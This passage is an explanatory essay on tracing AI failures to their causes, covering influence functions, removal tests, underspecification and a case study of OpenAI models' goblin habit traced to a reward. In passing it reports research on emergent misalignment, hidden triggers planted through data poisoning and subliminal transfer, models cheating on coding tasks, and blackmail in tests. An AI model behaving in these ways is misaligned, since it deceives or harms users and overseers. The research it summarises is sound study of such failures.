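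The severity of the harm also matters, although the harm comes after all the events under investigation. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed participants three incident scenarios followed by an investigation's findings, and varied only what happened to the patient. Lea's doctoral thesis reports that when the patient was harmed more severely, participants held staff more responsible and were more likely to recommend punishment. Expertise in safety reduced the effect but did not remove it.

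None of these experiments involved a trained model. Investigators might blame people less when a model is involved, since they can say "the model learned it" without accusing anyone in the room. That explanation also doesn't identify who chose the training examples.

### One category per incident

Companies that run AI systems have to count failures, and counting encourages them to settle on one cause for each. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. Inference here means running a finished model to answer users' requests. They and their colleagues assigned each incident to one of four categories: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) or operations. About 60% of the incidents were assigned to the inference engine and about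 20% to infrastructure.

Where several factors had contributed to an incident, the study chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary as the root cause. For example, if a summary read "Requests timed out after a faulty rollout", the incident would be assigned to the inference engine, where the study's rulebook places timeouts. If the engineer had instead written "A faulty rollout caused requests to time out", the same incident would count as an operational failure because the rollout came first.

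The rule does make the labels consistent. When the team relabelled a sample of 31 incidents, about 90% of the labels matched and kappa was 0.89, far above the figures from the Dutch hospitals. But two people who follow the same tie-breaking rule will agree whether or not the rule picks the most important cause. The Microsoft team needed a practical way to sort outages, and it did record other things about each incident, including why monitoring failed to detect it. That amounts to a second branch, though the root-cause percentages don't include it.

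None of the four categories covers training. That suits a study of timeouts and crashes, but a harmful learned habit would have to go somewhere else, perhaps under "invalid output", which the rulebook lists as a model configuration problem.

### Language models as investigators

Models now also help with investigations, as the AWS assistant does with its guided whys. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) examined how well models reason about causes when the right answer is known. They gave six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the alerts from 300 faults in two cloud software systems. For each fault, a model had to offer three ranked hypotheses, naming the faulty component, the type of fault and the path by which the trouble had spread. In some runs the model received all the information at once, and in others it explored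 the system step by step with simple tools. Across the different models and settings, there were 48,000 runs.

The best model's three hypotheses included the right component and fault type 36% of the time on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. The models had 3 billion to 104 billion parameters and were well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these scores don't indicate how well a current assistant would do. The models' reasoning errors are more useful, because several match the habits of human investigators.

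Riddell and colleagues listed 16 reasoning failures and had a stronger model, GPT-5, look for them in 3,073 transcripts. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its assessments. Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after evidence had contradicted it. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

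Accuracy often rose slightly when the researchers withheld one type of alert, the records of calls between services. The models had been concentrating on these calls and neglecting other connections, such as two services sharing a machine. The researchers also required three hypotheses, and models that had one or two good ideas often added a weak one to fill the list. A team that must produce five whys is under similar pressure to add weak answers.

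The study also distinguishes possible paths from true ones. For each hypothesis, the researchers checked whether the path followed real connections in the system. On the harder system, when Meta's Llama 3.3 could explore with tools, its three hypotheses included at least one possible path in 73% of cases, but the right component and fault type in fewer than 2%. A reviewer who checked only whether each step could lead to the next would have accepted most of those answers.

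Ranganathan and colleagues counted categories, and Riddell and colleagues counted errors in simulated diagnosis. Neither study counted how often written reports on AI failures follow more than one branch, stop early, or fill a gap with a guess. To find out, researchers would need to collect reports and record what evidence the investigators had for each link.

### The tank story

Machine learning has its own version of the Washington Monument story. An army wants a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on photographs with and without tanks. It sorts new photographs from the same set almost perfectly but fails in the field. Someone notices that the photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

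The writer Gwern Branwen searched for the source and collected many versions, the earliest full one from 1992. They differ in almost every detail. Some reverse the weather, some make the difference the time of day, and in some the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. Hardly any cite a source. Branwen concluded that the failure probably never happened and that the story most likely began with a question from the 1960s. Researchers were then working on finding tanks in photographs, and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking, after a talk on such work, whether the two sets of pictures might have differed in some other way, such as the weather. If Branwen is right, people later retold a sensible question as if it were a finding.

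The kind of failure in the story is nonetheless real. Robert Geirhos and colleagues named it shortcut learning in a 2020 review. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on something that merely accompanied the right answer.

In a 2018 study of more than 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from a hospital they had not trained on. Another network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the hospital would help predict pneumonia, because 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed it and only about 1% of those from another did. Ranking X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate would have put a random patient with pneumonia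 above a random patient without it 86% of the time.

So far, this shows only that the networks could have used a shortcut. Zech and colleagues then varied the training data, making pneumonia equally common at the two hospitals in some sets and ten times as common at one of them in others. The imbalance improved the networks' scores on new X-rays from those two hospitals but not on X-rays from the third, as you would expect if the networks were using the hospital as a clue.

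In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a simpler shortcut in an older type of image classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard collection had a photographer's source tag in the corner. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, it classified the car as a horse.

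## What "the model learned it" claims, and how to test it

Lapuschkin and colleagues moved the source tag from one picture to another, and the classifier's answer moved with it. They would have missed this if they had stopped at the true explanation that "the classifier learned it from the photographs".

"The model learned it" is true of nearly everything a trained model does, because a language model produces only gibberish before training. The hospital's model learned to leave out the penicillin allergy, but it also learned to spell "penicillin", to write in sentences and to put the diagnosis near the top. The answer rules out a few possibilities, such as hospital software that cut the allergy from the record before the model ran, but it doesn't explain why the model learned to leave the allergy out rather than include it.

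### Omitted rather than included

When a journalist asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) recounts the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's point that Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all.

Many philosophers and psychologists think that every why-question involves such a contrast, even if nobody states it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an explanation should cite an event in the history of the fact that would not have been part of the history of the foil. Peter Lipton similarly required a causal difference between the two, according to *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025).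 "The model learned it" meets neither requirement, because training would also be part of the history of a summary that included the allergy.

Different foils lead to different investigations. The hospital could ask why the model dropped the allergy but kept the patient's diabetes, and compare how the doctors' summaries had treated the two. Or it could ask why this version of the model drops allergies when last year's did not, and look only at what changed between the two versions. Lipton thought such questions were easier than plain "why" questions because an investigator can answer them completely without knowing every cause of the event. This helps with a model whose full causal history includes trillions of words. *Explainable AI* (2017) recommends Lipton's point to AI researchers.

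### Four claims and four remedies

If the hospital asks why the model omitted the allergy, the answer "the model learned it" could mean at least four things.

| Claim | In the allergy case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The data contained the behaviour | Doctors' summaries left out allergies that were in the records | Restore the missing lines |
| The reward favoured it | Drafts without the allergy line scored higher | Change the scoring |
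| It generalised from training on something else | The model learned to drop background details from news articles, and did the same with patients | Change the news training, or add examples that show where the habit should stop |
| Training never covered the situation, and an earlier tendency remained | No training patient had an allergy, so the model summarises as it would have done after pretraining | Add patients with allergies |

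The team's order for "better data" would suit some of these and waste money on others. If the reward favours short drafts, corrected summaries may help only until the next round of reinforcement learning pushes the model back towards leaving things out. One developer traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal. If no training patient had an allergy, the team has no bad summaries to correct, and the tendency may come from pretraining. Another developer traced blackmail in tests to pretraining.

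Generalisation from other training is the least intuitive of the four. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions about topics such as personal relationships, its worldview and safety. A second model judged about 45% of the answers misaligned, or broadly harmful. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and harmless data of the same kind doesn't produce it to a comparable degree.

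*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives a gentler example, in which models that learned to answer with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book could begin to answer general questions as if they lived in the nineteenth century. An investigator who searched the training data for nineteenth-century opinions would find only bird names.

### Searching the data and comparing rewards

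The easiest test is to search the training data for the behaviour. The hospital's team could take every training summary whose record listed an allergy and count how many left the allergy out. If 40% did, the training data would be a plausible cause, but if only one in a thousand did, the team would have good reason to look elsewhere first.

A search for matching examples can miss the cause, though. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers. A fresh copy of the model, trained on those lists and ordinary ones, then answered in German when a prompt contained a particular name. None of the lists contained a German word. A search can also find matching examples that made little difference, and nobody can tell that by reading them.

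Investigators can test whether the reward favoured a behaviour by scoring pairs of outputs that differ only in that behaviour. Suppose drafts without the allergy line average 7.8 out of 10, and the same drafts with it average 7.4. Reinforcement learning would then push the model to leave the line out. But the line also makes a draft longer, so investigators should score a third version that replaces it with a harmless sentence of the same length. If that version also gets 7.4, the scoring penalises length, and the model may be dropping other things besides allergies.

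A gap in scores shows which way training pushed the model, but not how far the model moved. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model produces during training. If every draft it wrote during training had included the allergy, none would have received the higher score for omitting it.

When the score comes from human raters, the reward may have its own data problem. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports using as few as 50 validation examples to detect two biases in records of raters' preferences, towards long answers and towards sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

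### Why a flat line doesn't clear a stage

Developers who keep checkpoints can test each one and plot how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose the hospital's model omits 2% of allergies after supervised fine-tuning and 8% after reinforcement learning. The increase indicates that something in reinforcement learning made the omissions more common, but the earlier stages may also have contributed.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested that inference on cognitive biases such as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, with 0 for no systematic effect. On one measure of belief bias, T5 went from −0.03 after pretraining to 0.50 after fine-tuning, and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Because both models started near zero, these scores alone would suggest that fine-tuning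 caused the biases.

Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own fine-tuning data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases. Models that shared pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared fine-tuning data. Versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. Pretraining had apparently left tendencies that hardly showed until fine-tuning. The experiment compares whole patterns of bias in a few models, so it doesn't settle the origin of any single bias, but it does show that a near-zero rate of a behavior after a training stage doesn't rule out that stage as the source.

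Later stages can also differ in how much of an earlier stage they undo. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of a model whose pretraining ended with either ordinary web text or text about safety. Both branches then went through the same post-training. In a repeat of the experiment on the model Pythia, preference training, which teaches a model to favour the responses raters prefer, lowered safety scores by an average of 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 in the safety branch. The Pythia branches were not equally safe when preference training began, so the paper treats this repeat as supporting evidence. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

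Opposing pressures can also produce a flat line. The hospital's fine-tuning summaries might encourage omission while safety examples in the same stage discourage it. The rate then stays at 2%, even though it would have fallen to zero without the bad summaries.

### The influence of one training example

Retraining the model once without each of its training examples would show how much every one of them mattered, but for a large model this would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the answer from a single trained model. The technique comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into modern machine learning. In its usual form, the influence of a training example z on a behaviour f is:

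I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ (theta) is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- L(z, θ) is the loss, the model's error on the example z.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss, a list with one slope for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the error on z would grow if that parameter increased slightly.
- f(θ) is a number that stands for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a summary without the allergy line, and ∇f(θ) is the list of its slopes.
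- The raised T means "transposed". It lays the list out as a row, so that multiplying it by a column of numbers gives a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of the curvature of the average training loss. Its entries are the rates at which each slope changes as each parameter changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula comes from asking what would happen if z counted slightly more in training. A fully trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, where the average loss has no slope in any direction. Extra weight on z tilts the valley by ∇L, which moves the bottom. The bottom moves further in directions where the valley curves less, so the formula divides by the curvature. The minus sign appears because training moves downhill. Multiplying this movement by the slopes of f gives the change in behaviour.

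For a model with a single parameter, if the loss on z has a slope of −4, the curvature is 2 and f has a slope of 3, then I(z) = −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. A positive influence means more weight on z would increase the behaviour. In a training set of 1,000 examples, each has a weight of one thousandth, so removing z should lower f by about 0.006.

Several of these assumptions don't hold for real models. Developers rarely train until the model reaches the bottom of a valley, and the loss of a neural network may have many valleys. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also describes a tiny change in an example's weight, while an investigator usually wants to know the effect of removing one example, or a thousand, entirely.

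### Do the estimates predict retraining?

Researchers can check influence estimates by retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses results from retraining the small model GPT-2 100 times, each time on a different half of the training data. The influence scores predict which retrained models will do better or worse on a given passage. A rank correlation compares the predicted order with the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing would score about 0.

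Early results on language models were discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They blamed the approximations and incomplete training but also, more fundamentally, the fact that changes in parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did far better by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, and calculating an example's effect through every step of training. When they removed random sets of 1% of the instruction examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google model, their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. The older methods they tested did no better than chance. An outsider could not easily repeat this because it requires the developer's data and an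 exactly reproducible training run.

Later tests of the methods that need less computation have had conflicting results. Paulo and colleagues ranked their bad-advice examples by estimated influence on misalignment, removed some and retrained, with 12 runs for each test. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, so most of the misalignment remained. Removing the least influential fifth raised the rate to almost 55%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. The estimates had clearly identified examples that affected misalignment. A reader would probably have missed what set those examples apart, since removing the ones that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

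*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers ranked examples in the fine-tuning data of four models by how helpful they estimated each to be. One example rated as helpful asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. They then deleted the top-ranked and bottom-ranked examples or doubled their weight, but the effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went the wrong way.

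The methods look better for planted facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) corrupted training examples, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten examples the methods ranked highest for each corrupted name and retrained. This weakened the false fact more than removing examples chosen by simpler search methods.

Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a simple image classifier, for which the effects could be calculated exactly, to show that deleting an example and increasing its weight can produce different rankings, as can two measures of the same behaviour. An investigator who reports "the most influential summaries" should therefore state f and the change to the data that the score refers to.

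Adding up individual scores is also unreliable. Two nearly identical summaries may each look important, but adding both to the data has about the same effect as adding one. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) added a term for each pair of examples, and the resulting estimates matched the results of retraining more closely in all six settings tested. *f-INE* (2025) reports that several common methods gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating any influence estimate as definitive evidence about an individual example. That seems right on present results, but a team can still use an estimate to choose which examples to remove first.

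### Removal tests

A removal test involves retraining the model without the suspected cause. The hospital's vendor could start from the checkpoint before fine-tuning and train one model on all the summaries and another without those that omit allergies. It should also train a third with the same number of summaries removed at random, in case having less data changes the result by itself. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used this kind of control, training on a random half of the data, when testing whether filtering real post-training data reduced misalignment.

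If surgeons wrote most of the summaries that omit allergies, the vendor would also remove most of what the model learned about surgery by deleting those summaries. Restoring the missing allergy lines would be a cleaner test.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran removal tests on small language models trained from scratch. One test covered words like "anymore", which normally need a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Their largest model preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time. When they removed sentences containing the pattern from the training data and trained a new model, it did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so in this case the model had learned the behaviour from the matching sentences.

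The results were different for facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one, and accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from about 20%. The models may have picked up some facts indirectly or guessed them from related ones. Removal also improved a few answers. A model that had seen few mentions of Warsaw stopped giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly answered Prague.

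The study also compared these tests with influence estimates. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some grammatical results were similar. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For words like "himself", the top ten results of a plain text search all contained the pattern, which was not true of any influence method, but the text search did worse for facts.

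A removal test can also rule out an obvious cause. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied models that learn from their own responses under the guidance of a teacher model. Such a student might become misaligned because it occasionally writes a misaligned response and training reinforces it. To test this, the researchers filtered out misaligned responses before each update, discarding 15–20% of the total. On a Llama model, misalignment was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it. The visibly misaligned responses had therefore not been driving the change, and the teacher's broader guidance remained the likelier source.

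Removing just one thing is harder in reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training material. If the vendor removes one early task, the model will write slightly different drafts afterwards, receive different scores and learn from those. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that these later changes are part of the effect being measured, and that methods that assume a fixed dataset leave them out.

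### One recipe, several models

Even a careful removal test compares only two models, and two models can differ even if nothing was removed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random seed, a number that sets chance elements of training like the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests that resembled real use. The researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

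"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on the usual test. The paper distinguishes this from most reported shortcut failures. For example, a skin cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots, because the marks help it classify the training images. You would expect every model trained on those images to have the same fault. When training is underspecified, one model may use a shortcut that the next one doesn't, even though both score equally well on the usual test.

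Later work has found similar variation in newer systems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points to the problem in medical imaging and calculates how much more evidence researchers need to claim that one model beats another. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did, and agreement was worse on rare words than on common ones. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests, the particular pretraining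 run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%, all with wide margins of error.

Suppose the hospital's vendor trains ten models on the same summaries, and three of the models often leave out allergies. The summaries may explain why the fault was possible, but not why the hospital's model was one of the three. Ilyas and Engstrom make the same point mathematically, since a change in the data can't explain a difference between models trained on the same data. Fixing the random seed removes this problem for one model, but the answer may not hold for the next model.

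*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking how an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In one demonstration, removing a data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. It would help the hospital to learn that restoring the allergy lines cuts the share of faulty models from three in ten to, say, one in fifty. The hospital would still have to test the particular model it meant to use.

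### Two repairs in two orders

Suppose the vendor suspects two causes: the summaries that omit allergies and a reward that favours short drafts. It trains models with neither cause, each cause alone, and both, then measures how often each model omits an allergy. The figures are invented.

| | Suspect summaries kept | Suspect summaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 8% | 7% |
| Corrected reward | 6% | 1% |

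How much of the failure a team attributes to the data depends on which repair it makes first. A team that removes the summaries first sees the rate fall from 8% to 7%, then to 1% when it corrects the reward, so it credits the data with 1 point and the reward with 6. A team that corrects the reward first sees the rate fall from 8% to 6%, then to 1% when it removes the summaries, so it credits the reward with 2 points and the data with 5. Both teams have the same four models and the same measurements, and the two repairs together lower the rate by 7 points in either order.

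If the effects simply added up, the two repairs together would lower the rate by 3 points, to 5%. They lower it by 7, and the extra 4 points come from the overlap. Either cause can sustain most of the habit without the other, so removing one seems to achieve little. A team that tested only the summaries might rule them out, although it could never get below 6% without removing them. The team could average each repair's effect over both orders of making them, as the Shapley value does in game theory, and attribute 3 points to the data and 4 to the reward. That is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the effect is still a joint one. The last 1% has some other cause.

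Detecting small differences also requires large samples. If the vendor tests each model on 1,000 patients with allergies, the 1-point difference between 8% and 7% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The vendor would need around 5,500 patients per model to reduce that to half a point, and would also need to repeat the training with several seeds.

Causes can also produce a failure together when each is nearly harmless alone. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits partly on 500 examples that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. It then mistook other digits with a patch for a 7 only 9.8% of the time. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without patches, the figure rose to 60.5%. The correct examples had helped the classifier connect the false label with the patch.

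Removing those correct examples would cut the error by about 50 percentage points, even though nothing is wrong with any of them. Removing the false labels would presumably prevent the error too. A removal test would then attribute almost the whole effect to each set, yet an auditor who examined either set alone would have seen little to worry about.

### When a remedy works

The vendor might skip all this and add 5,000 new summaries that mention allergies prominently. If the rate falls to 1%, the hospital has what it needs. But the new summaries could lower the rate whether the habit came from the old summaries, the reward, some other training or pretraining. Similarly, Card's bar-code reader would stop a nurse from giving a drug to the wrong patient, whatever had happened to the wristband.

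When deleting influential examples did not reliably change how often the models abstained, Luo and colleagues kept the same questions and rewrote the answers. Answers that declined to respond made the models abstain more, and answers that responded made them abstain less. The effects were larger and lasted longer than when they rewrote random examples, so the influence scores were useful for choosing which examples to rewrite. But each rewritten answer taught the models something new, so the experiment is good evidence that the new answers changed the behaviour and much weaker evidence that the old ones had caused it.

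To find the cause as well, a vendor would have to return to the old checkpoint, leave out the 5,000 new summaries, and remove the suspected causes both separately and together.

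## Tracing a verbal habit to a reward signal

From late 2025, successive versions of OpenAI's language models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into metaphors without being asked to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a reward signal. The case is useful because anyone can count how often a word appears, and because OpenAI kept asking why long after it could have said that the model had picked the word up somewhere.

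### From complaints to a reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. By March, when GPT-5.4 came out, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *the goblins came back to haunt us*, and OpenAI investigated again. Arranged as a series of whys, its findings look like this:

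| Why? | OpenAI's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Why did users keep seeing goblins? | Newer models used the word more | "Goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 |
| Where did the mentions come from? | Mostly from a personality setting called "Nerdy" | Nerdy made up 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions |
| Why did Nerdy produce so many? | The reward for training that personality favoured them | Outputs with creature words scored higher in 76.2% of audited datasets |
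| Why did goblins also appear without Nerdy? | The habit spread from Nerdy training | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt |
| Why did GPT-5.5 have the habit too? | Creature words had got into its fine-tuning data | A search found many examples |

The answers form a single chain only as far as the reward. OpenAI gave that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so it doesn't explain why people who had never chosen Nerdy also saw mentions of goblins. The answers in the last two rows, which cover those people, need separate evidence.

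### Could it have been an internet trend?

Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. Based on the shares OpenAI reports, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as responses under the other settings.

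OpenAI used this imbalance to argue against another explanation, that the models had picked up an online fashion for goblins. In that case, the word should have spread more evenly across settings. If all had been equally affected, Nerdy would have accounted for about 2.5% of the mentions.

The argument works against explaining the habit by a fashion that affects all writing, but less well against one confined to nerds. A model that had learned how programmers and fantasy fans write might write that way mainly when prompted to be a nerd, even without a reward. Commenters on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written just before OpenAI published its account, mentioned sources for such a style. Older technical writers called mysterious faults gremlins, and an early Unix manual describes a gnome deep in the system who gathers the characters you type. OpenAI could test this by giving the Nerdy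 prompt to a checkpoint from before the personality training, but it says only that the prompt "partially explained the quirkiness".

The first figures also lack a baseline. A 175% rise means 2.75 times as many mentions, but that could be an increase from about 1 response in 100,000 to 3, or from about 1 in 100 to 3. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, lists absolute rates as missing from the account, along with the separate contributions of the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data.

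A raw count can also rise for reasons other than a tic, such as more users asking for fantasy stories. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, therefore define a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the context needs, and recommend comparing counts with writing that serves a similar purpose. OpenAI made at least one such distinction when it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, also said that the pattern was real. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that Arena plotted creature words across GPT models using its own traffic, where the models had no instruction to suppress them.

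### What the reward audit compared

Outsiders who noticed the models' goblin habit had no access to their training. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports about an hour of putting short questions to five GPT models, including asking each model ten times for a creature beginning with G. With no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. In 50 replies about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins twice. The post took this as evidence that the habit didn't come from training on human feedback, and leaned towards explaining it as a state that coding personas sometimes bring out. But the goblins appeared mostly in metaphors, which one-word answers can't contain. Ten tries can also miss a habit, since a phrase that appears in one answer in ten will be absent from ten answers about 35% of the time.

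OpenAI had the training outputs and their scores. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. Otherwise, the audit might have compared outputs from unrelated tasks, such as fantasy quests and tax advice. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. By contrast, when OpenAI investigated the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025, it suspected a combination of several changes.

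If creature words made no difference to the score, outputs containing them should score higher in about half of the datasets. How surprising 76.2% is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. If it was 16 out of 21, chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 1.3% of the time. If it was 160 out of 210, chance could be ruled out. The percentage also doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, and therefore how strongly training pushed the model towards goblins.

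It is also unclear whether the reward favored creature words themselves or a playful style that sometimes included them. OpenAI first writes that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures. Later, it describes a reward for playful style that spread creature words because some rewarded examples happened to contain them. Replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in an otherwise identical answer should lower its score if the reward favored creatures, but barely change it if the reward favored playfulness. OpenAI's audit can't separate these possibilities because it compared different answers, not edited copies of the same answer. The difference matters for the next model because a reward for playfulness could reinforce some other verbal habit after the creature words are removed, as Bogdanovici expects.

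Models sometimes pick up a feature that merely accompanies good scores. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to write small software tools. Early on, its better tools tended to contain helper functions. By the sixth training step, it was writing such elaborate helpers that the tool's intended name no longer matched any function in the code. The failure was visible in a separate count of mismatched names, but not in the reward.

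To establish that the Nerdy reward caused the habit, OpenAI would need to remove the suspected part of the reward and retrain the model, and it reports no such test. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removed part of a reward by having two judges with different preferences score every output, then splitting the scores into a part the judges shared and a part on which they differed. Training on the shared part alone passed less of the preference to the model, even though it changed the model just as much overall. OpenAI could retrain from an earlier checkpoint after subtracting the bonus for creature words from the Nerdy score.

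### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins over training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For instance, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 2% to 6%, the rate without it might have gone from 0.02% to almost 0.06%.

Transfer would produce this pattern, since the model uses the same parameters under every prompt. But so would anything else in training that raised both rates, such as another reward for lively writing. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. Training without the Nerdy reward would help distinguish these explanations.

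Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a habit of mentioning goblins spreads to other system prompts. They fine-tuned small open models on thousands of answers that all mentioned goblins, changing only the system prompt. When they used the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed with that prompt. The goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than under others. When they used "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread, and one model, Qwen3-4B, mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others.

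Whether the habit spread to other prompts depended heavily on what the model had learned earlier. Goblin training under three specific prompts left the rate under other prompts at only 0.4%. But when the model had first been taught the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%. Nerdy training might therefore spread the habit only in a model that already has it.

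These results suggest that transfer is possible but not automatic. They come from supervised fine-tuning on examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI suspects reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning experiment, but on a different habit, cheating on coding tasks. The model cheated in 50% of its answers under the training prompt and in 42–55% under three other prompts, including one that told it not to cheat.

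They also found that penalising changes to the answers Qwen3-4B gave with no system prompt cut its goblin rate outside the training prompt from 39% to 4.5%. This could be a useful remedy for OpenAI, but it wouldn't identify the cause, because the penalty would suppress goblins whatever their source.

### A loop instead of a chain

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI thinks this reuse turned the reward's effect into a feedback loop:

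1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring outputs contain "goblin".
3. The model writes "goblin" more often.
4. Some of its outputs become fine-tuning examples.
5. Training on them makes "goblin" more likely still, which leads back to step 3.

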